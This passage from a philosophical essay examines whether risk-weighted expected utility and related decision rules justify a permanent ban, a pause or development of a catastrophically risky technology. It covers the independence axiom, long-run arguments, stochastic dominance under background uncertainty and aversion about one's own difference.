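A society can still limit its successors' options through treaties and constitutions, and a permanent ban is the most drastic way to do so. A less drastic way is to set a strict condition for ending the pause. In the example, a later society with a k of 2 would develop the technology once the chance of utopia exceeded 71 percent. The current society, which gives good news a 50 percent chance, would want its successor to wait until the chance of utopia exceeded 82 percent. If good news had only a 10 percent chance, the current society would set the threshold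 at 95 percent.

If later governments kept to the strict condition, a pause would be at least as good as a permanent ban in this model. A permanent ban might be easier to maintain, because governments that wanted to develop the technology could exaggerate the chance of utopia to justify ending a pause. But anyone who doubts that later governments would respect a strict condition should also doubt that those governments would respect a permanent ban.

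### Is this a problem for the ban or for REU?

A defender of REU could say the immediate ban is attractive because it guarantees 0, and waiting gives up that guarantee. Many people make the same judgment when they choose the certain million in the Allais case. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example "Doom Twice or Once?", this defense doesn't work.

In a hypothetical case, civilizations exist on Earth and one other planet. There is a 70 percent chance that both will become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30 percent chance that both will become dystopias, worth −100 each. At k = 2, this gamble has a negative REU, so a risk-averse decision-maker would rather have neither civilization. They can end Earth's civilization now and let the other continue, which has an REU of −2. Or they can wait to see whether people will be able to reach the other planet and end its civilization too. The probability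 that people will be able to do this is one half.

Waiting gives a 35 percent chance of a utopia on the other planet, a 15 percent chance of a dystopia there, and a 50 percent chance that both planets are empty. It is worth −15.5, even though it only adds a chance of replacing a gamble worth −2 with an outcome worth 0. The value falls because the new middle outcome reduces the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, but reduces the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

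Neither choice guarantees anything about the other planet, so the appeal of certainty can't explain the result. There is also no new evidence that could mislead anyone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore find the result harder to explain away than a refusal of free information. They note that someone who only wanted to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait for the ability to prevent it elsewhere, while someone averse to risk might not. They leave open whether this is a strong reason to reject REU.

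The same calculation is a problem for anyone who uses REU to defend a ban that might fail. Suppose an attempted ban has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and if it fails, development goes ahead with the same 70 percent chance of utopia. The attempt is also worth −15.5, whereas allowing development is worth −2. A successful ban would be better than development, and a failed attempt would leave society no worse off than not trying. Yet under REU, society should not try unless the ban is at least 97 percent likely to succeed.

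The chance of success a ban needs falls quickly as development becomes more dangerous. If development has a 60 percent chance of utopia, the ban needs about a 46 percent chance of success. If development has a 50 percent chance of utopia, any attempt at a ban is worthwhile at k = 2. So the problem makes REU a poor guide when a safe ban and development are almost equally good, but it does not undermine every risk-averse argument for a ban.

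In those close cases, the result is a stronger argument against REU than for a permanent ban. A chance to replace a gamble with something better, without giving anything up, should not make a society worse off. Someone who agrees can still be cautious about misery, but needs a different rule for decisions made in stages.

Expected utility can also favor a permanent ban over a pause if later governments are likely to misjudge the evidence. Suppose development has only a 40 percent chance of utopia, so its expected utility is −20. If research during a pause would reveal nothing useful, but a later government had an even chance of wrongly taking it as proof of safety and going ahead, pausing would be worth −10. An immediate permanent ban would be worth 0 if it held. A society could therefore prefer a permanent ban because it distrusts future governments, even if it is not risk averse.

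## Whether moral choices should be risk averse, and about what

In the example of the ban that might fail, a chance of replacing development with something better made society worse off under REU. That result violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under the axiom, if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. A failed ban leads to development, just as if nobody had tried, so only the cases in which the ban succeeds should matter. The usual Allais preferences also violate the axiom, because they depend on what both gambles pay on tickets 1 to 89.

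Buchak rejects the axiom. Only one ticket will be drawn, so in her view the probabilities alone can't determine how far a good result on some tickets makes up for a bad result on others. This is a reasonable defense of the Allais choices, where one gamble guarantees a million dollars, but it is a weaker defense of the attempted ban, because the ban doesn't guarantee any outcome.

### What the axiom leaves open

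Someone who accepts the axiom can still be risk averse about value. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that the standard axioms only require people to maximize the expectation of some increasing function of value, which can curve as sharply as they like. A person who cares only about saving lives, and counts every life equally, can satisfy all the axioms and still prefer a 51 percent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000.

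So accepting or rejecting the axiom doesn't settle whether to ban a technology. Suppose a society's utility is the square root of the value of its future, and relinquishing the technology secures half the value of success. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is then 29.3 percent, the same as under REU with k = 2. When extinction is the only danger, setting utility equal to value raised to the power 1/k always gives the same limit as REU with that k.

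The axioms imply risk neutrality about value only with a further premise. Tarsney thinks the most natural source for it is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. On this assumption, a 50 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen half of the population, because each person has a 50 percent chance of dying either way. This rules out risk aversion about the total number of deaths. Jones and Bostrom both treat extinction this way, but anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse has a reason to reject Harsanyi's premise.

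### Whether caution averages out

A different argument for risk neutrality starts from the fact that people make many choices, so good and bad luck tend to average out. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would therefore want us to maximize expected value consistently across a series of moral choices, and that this preference should guide each choice in the series.

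*Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) uses a similar argument against REU. If people judge each action by the long-term plan it belongs to, REU recommends approximately the same actions as expected utility theory. If they may instead group their decisions in other ways, REU no longer captures a stable attitude to risk, because how cautious a person is will depend on the grouping.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, tests this with two ways to spend $50. One pays for surgery that is sure to cure one person of blindness. The other pays for lobbying with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. At k = 2, a single lobbying donation is worth only about 0.01 cures. But Wilkinson proves that if the risk function has no sudden jumps, REU favors the option with the higher expected value when the choice is repeated often enough.

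Wilkinson is mistaken that 11 repetitions are enough for lobbying to rank above surgery at k = 2. Eleven lobbying donations have a 90 percent chance of curing nobody. At k = 2 they are worth about 1.1 cures, while 11 surgeries are worth 11. The ranking changes only after about 320,000 repetitions. If the lobbying could cure 200 people instead of 101, about 110 repetitions would be enough. Repetition removes the effect of risk aversion fairly quickly when the riskier option is much better on average, but it can take longer than a human lifetime when the riskier option is only slightly better.

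Wilkinson also thinks agreement in everyday choices wouldn't make REU redundant. Most moral theories agree about everyday choices, and nobody rejects utilitarianism for that reason. The important question is whether the theories disagree when the stakes are highest.

### A choice that society makes once

Buchak noted that society gets only one try at a gamble with extinction. A supporter of the long-run argument can reply that this is still one of many gambles, even if the others are different. Wilkinson also proves a version of the result for this case. With enough later gambles, of almost any kind, REU will give the same answer as expected value about the present one. But for any number of later gambles, the two will still differ if the stakes of the present one are high enough.

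This choice puts the whole human future at stake. Suppose relinquishing the technology secures half of V, developing it has a 40 percent chance of ending in extinction, and society has a k of 2. Considered alone, relinquishing is worth 0.5V and development 0.36V. Society would switch to development only if its other gambles had a combined standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results could vary) of about 0.6V. If each had a standard deviation of a thousandth of V, that would take about 370,000 gambles, each with far more at stake than any decision a government normally makes.

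Extinction also ends the series, so later gambles can't make up for it. Imagine a society that can develop a series of dangerous technologies, each of which has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise makes the future 20 percent better. Each technology raises the expected value of the future by 8 percent, so developing all 50 raises it about 47-fold, but the chance that anyone survives is only 0.5 percent. At k = 2, each technology lowers the value of the future by 2.8 percent, and all 50 together lower it by 76 percent. Repetition widens the gap between the two rules here because a single extinction wipes out the gains from all the other technologies.

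There might still be a long run if we count other civilizations. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* argues that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, given plausible empirical assumptions. Evidential decision theory judges an action partly by what it is evidence for. If many distant civilizations reason much as we do, our choice to develop a technology is evidence that they will develop it too. Suppose 100 civilizations make the same choice and their results are independent. With k = 2 and relinquishing again worth half of V, the highest acceptable chance of extinction rises from 29 to 47 percent. But if the danger lies in the technology itself, so that it kills either everyone who builds it or no one, the results don't average out and the limit stays at 29 percent.

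### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to argue for following expected value, even in a single choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is a mistake, and REU implies this too.

A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death doesn't by itself dominate doing nothing, which is sure to avoid the death. But a person who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there already is. For any given level, saving two lives lifts the total to at least that level if it would otherwise have fallen short by up to two lives. Causing a death drops the total below that level if it would otherwise have been above it by less than one life. When totals slightly above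 and slightly below each level are about equally likely, the gamble is about twice as likely to lift the total to that level as to drop it below. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching every level, so it dominates doing nothing, and even a very cautious person should take it.

The argument works only if the probabilities of extreme totals shrink slowly. In this example, it is enough that the probability density changes by no more than a factor of two across any range worth three lives. A bell curve violates this condition far from its center, but many other distributions satisfy it. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) independently proved that suitable background risk can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant.

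In ordinary choices, a little uncertainty about background value can make a gamble dominant even if its expected value is only slightly positive. If the gamble instead has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people, its expected value is positive when the chance of saving them is above 25 percent. Tarsney shows that it becomes dominant above about 25.2 percent for someone who is 95 percent sure that the background value lies within a range worth 1,000 lives.

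The background uncertainty has to be much larger for a ban, because the gamble is over V. The next table uses the same shape of distribution as Tarsney's example and gives the chance of catastrophe below which development dominates a ban. The ban secures half of V in the extinction column and is worth about 0 in the misery column. Under expected value, the limit is 50 percent in both columns.

| 95% range for the background value | Extinction | Misery worth −V |
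|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1V of the best guess | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Within V | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Within 10V | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Within 100V | 49.6% | 49.3% |

Below these limits, a person who respects dominance can't prefer the ban, however risk averse they are. The background is everything humanity's decision doesn't affect, such as civilizations in other galaxies. If Forethought is right that there may be very many of them, a range of 10V or more is plausible.

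The argument also requires the background to be independent of the gamble, which is harder to believe. Suppose nobody knows whether advanced civilizations usually end in misery. If they do, the rest of the universe is probably full of suffering, and developing the technology here is also more likely to end in misery. Development would then do most of its harm when the total is already low, which is what a cautious person wants to avoid, and it might no longer dominate the ban.

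Tarsney wanted a theory that would let people refuse extreme long shots. If a possible benefit becomes ever larger and ever less likely, with the same expected value, dominance eventually disappears. But the theory may still not let people refuse some very long shots. In Forethought's gamble between a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a safe society in the solar system, the safe society was preferred when k was above 4.4. But if someone's 95 percent range for the background extends more than about 300,000 times the safe society's value in either direction, with the same shape of distribution, the gamble dominates and no degree of risk aversion can justify refusing it. Our galaxy alone has far more than 300,000 stars, so a person unsure how many of them support flourishing societies would have that much uncertainty.

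The expected value of the future may be undefined. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence supports a probability distribution for the future's value in which extreme results are too likely for the average to be defined. Maximizing expected value then gives no answer unless the rule is extended. Wilkinson proposes an extension, but also gives an argument for risk aversion in moral decisions. Dominance can sometimes rank options that have no expected value, which is one of Tarsney's reasons for preferring it.

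### Bad worlds and wasted efforts

The risk aversion discussed so far concerns how good the world will be. Laura Duffy's 2023 models for Rethink Priorities show how much the results change when donors are instead risk averse about the difference their own gift makes.

Duffy compared charitable projects that distribute bed nets, promote road safety laws, improve the lives of farmed hens and shrimp, or reduce existential risk. The existential-risk projects were either conservative or risky. The risky ones were less likely to have an effect and more likely to do harm, but did more good on average. Duffy modeled each kind twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

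One of the rules applied REU to states of the world. Three others were based only on the difference a donation makes. The first used REU's weights on that difference, and the second gave more weight to larger harms. The third took a range of estimates of the project's average effect and gave more weight to the worse ones. Duffy also tried adding ambiguity aversion to ordinary REU.

The scores in the next table are powers of ten. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 donated, and −3 means a loss of 1,000 units. The units can differ between rules, so the scores are best compared within a column. The table uses the longer-lasting versions of the existential-risk projects.

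| Project | Expected value | REU, moderate | REU with high ambiguity aversion | Difference-making REU, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Bed nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Under REU, the risky project's score falls from 5.0 to 4.3, but the project is still the best of the four. When the same kind of caution is applied to the difference the donor makes, its score is −5.3, a loss of about 200,000 units per $1,000. Even the conservative project is then worse than doing nothing.

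Even mild caution can produce this result. Someone might give up a certain rescue of 10 people only for at least a 3 percent chance of saving 1,000, while an expected-value maximizer would accept anything above 1 percent. In a rule of the form x^k, a 3 percent threshold corresponds to a k of only about 1.3, yet Duffy found that this person would not want to fund any of the existential-risk projects.

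The two existential-risk projects differ most clearly in the ambiguity column. The conservative one still scores 3.6, while the risky one becomes harmful because a cautious donor gives so much weight to the estimates in which it backfires. A campaign for a ban could resemble either project, depending on how likely it is to provoke secret development or a crackdown. The models leave out the possibility of a miserable future, so these results don't test Pettigrew's worry about it.

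### Why aversion about one's own difference goes wrong

Greaves and colleagues argue that people who are averse to making no difference are not acting purely out of concern for the world. In a version of their example, a coin toss and a person's choice together determine how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

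Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. At k = 2, a person who looks only at these additions values B at 5.25 and therefore chooses A. But before either addition, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. A therefore gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

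The problem gets worse when several people reason this way. Suppose each of two people can save two lives for certain, but with a side effect as bad as losing 0.9 of a life. Each can instead take a gamble that saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If both gamble, they are certain to save four lives. But at k = 2 each person values their own gamble at one life and the safe option at 1.1, so both choose the safe option. Together they save the equivalent of 2.2 lives instead of four. Two governments could make the same mistake when deciding whether to fund rival safety programs, only one of which can work.

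Greaves and colleagues do not call such preferences wrong. They suggest that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, which is different from wanting the world to be better. That motive is understandable in a donor with $1,000, but it is a much weaker reason for a government to expose everyone to a danger or deny everyone a benefit.

### How the default decides a ban

When a society applies this rule to a ban, the result can depend on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose giving up the technology guarantees half of V, and developing it has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction.

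If development is already under way, a ban is the intervention. It loses 0.5V if the technology would have succeeded and gains 0.5V if the technology would have caused extinction. At k = 2, the difference that the ban makes is worth

−0.5V + ¼ × V = −0.25V,

so society should let development continue.

If nobody is developing the technology, development is the intervention. It gains 0.5V if it succeeds and loses 0.5V if it fails, so it is also worth −0.25V, and society should leave the technology alone. The technology and the odds are the same in both cases, and REU applied to the state of the world favors the ban in both, since the ban is worth 0.5V and development 0.25V.

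The next table shows the gap at k = 2 for other values of b, the share of V that relinquishing secures.

| b | Break-even chance of extinction under expected value | Start development only below | Stop development only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.1% | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 68.4% | 94.9% |

In the top row, a society that would refuse to start a project with a 6 percent chance of causing extinction would let the same project continue even if the chance were 30 percent. A developer could exploit this by starting work before anyone made a decision, so that a ban became the option that might do harm.

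Ambiguity aversion produces the same bias when it applies to the difference one makes. Suppose the chance of success is between 30 and 70 percent, and society puts three quarters of the weight on the worse end. Choosing either development or the ban over the other then makes a difference of between −0.2V and 0.2V, so whichever one counts as the intervention is worth −0.1V. If society instead evaluates the resulting state of the world, the ban is better, at 0.5V against 0.4V for development.

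Greaves and colleagues accept a "do nothing" baseline only for the sake of argument. One could instead compare the two options directly, but then each would look like a harmful change from the other. They note that such comparisons can also rank options in a cycle when the person choosing is risk averse.

### The human future and the rest of the universe

Caution about states of the world doesn't need a default, but it does require deciding how much of the world to include. A society with a k of 2 that considers only the human future, and can secure half of V by giving up the technology, should reject development if the chance of extinction is 40 percent. If the society also cares about other civilizations, and its 95 percent range for their value is within 10V of its best guess, development dominates the ban at that level of risk. If it still chose the ban, it would be choosing the option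 less likely to reach any given level of total value, the same mistake Greaves and colleagues find in the cautious donor.

The society could defend its choice by giving humanity extra weight. Greaves and colleagues allow that benevolence may favor the people closest to us. If the society values the human future 100 times as heavily as value elsewhere, a background range of 10V counts as only 0.1V. Development then dominates only when the risk of extinction is close to zero, and ordinary risk aversion can favor the ban again. A government that answers to its own citizens can accept that partiality more easily than an impartial utilitarian.
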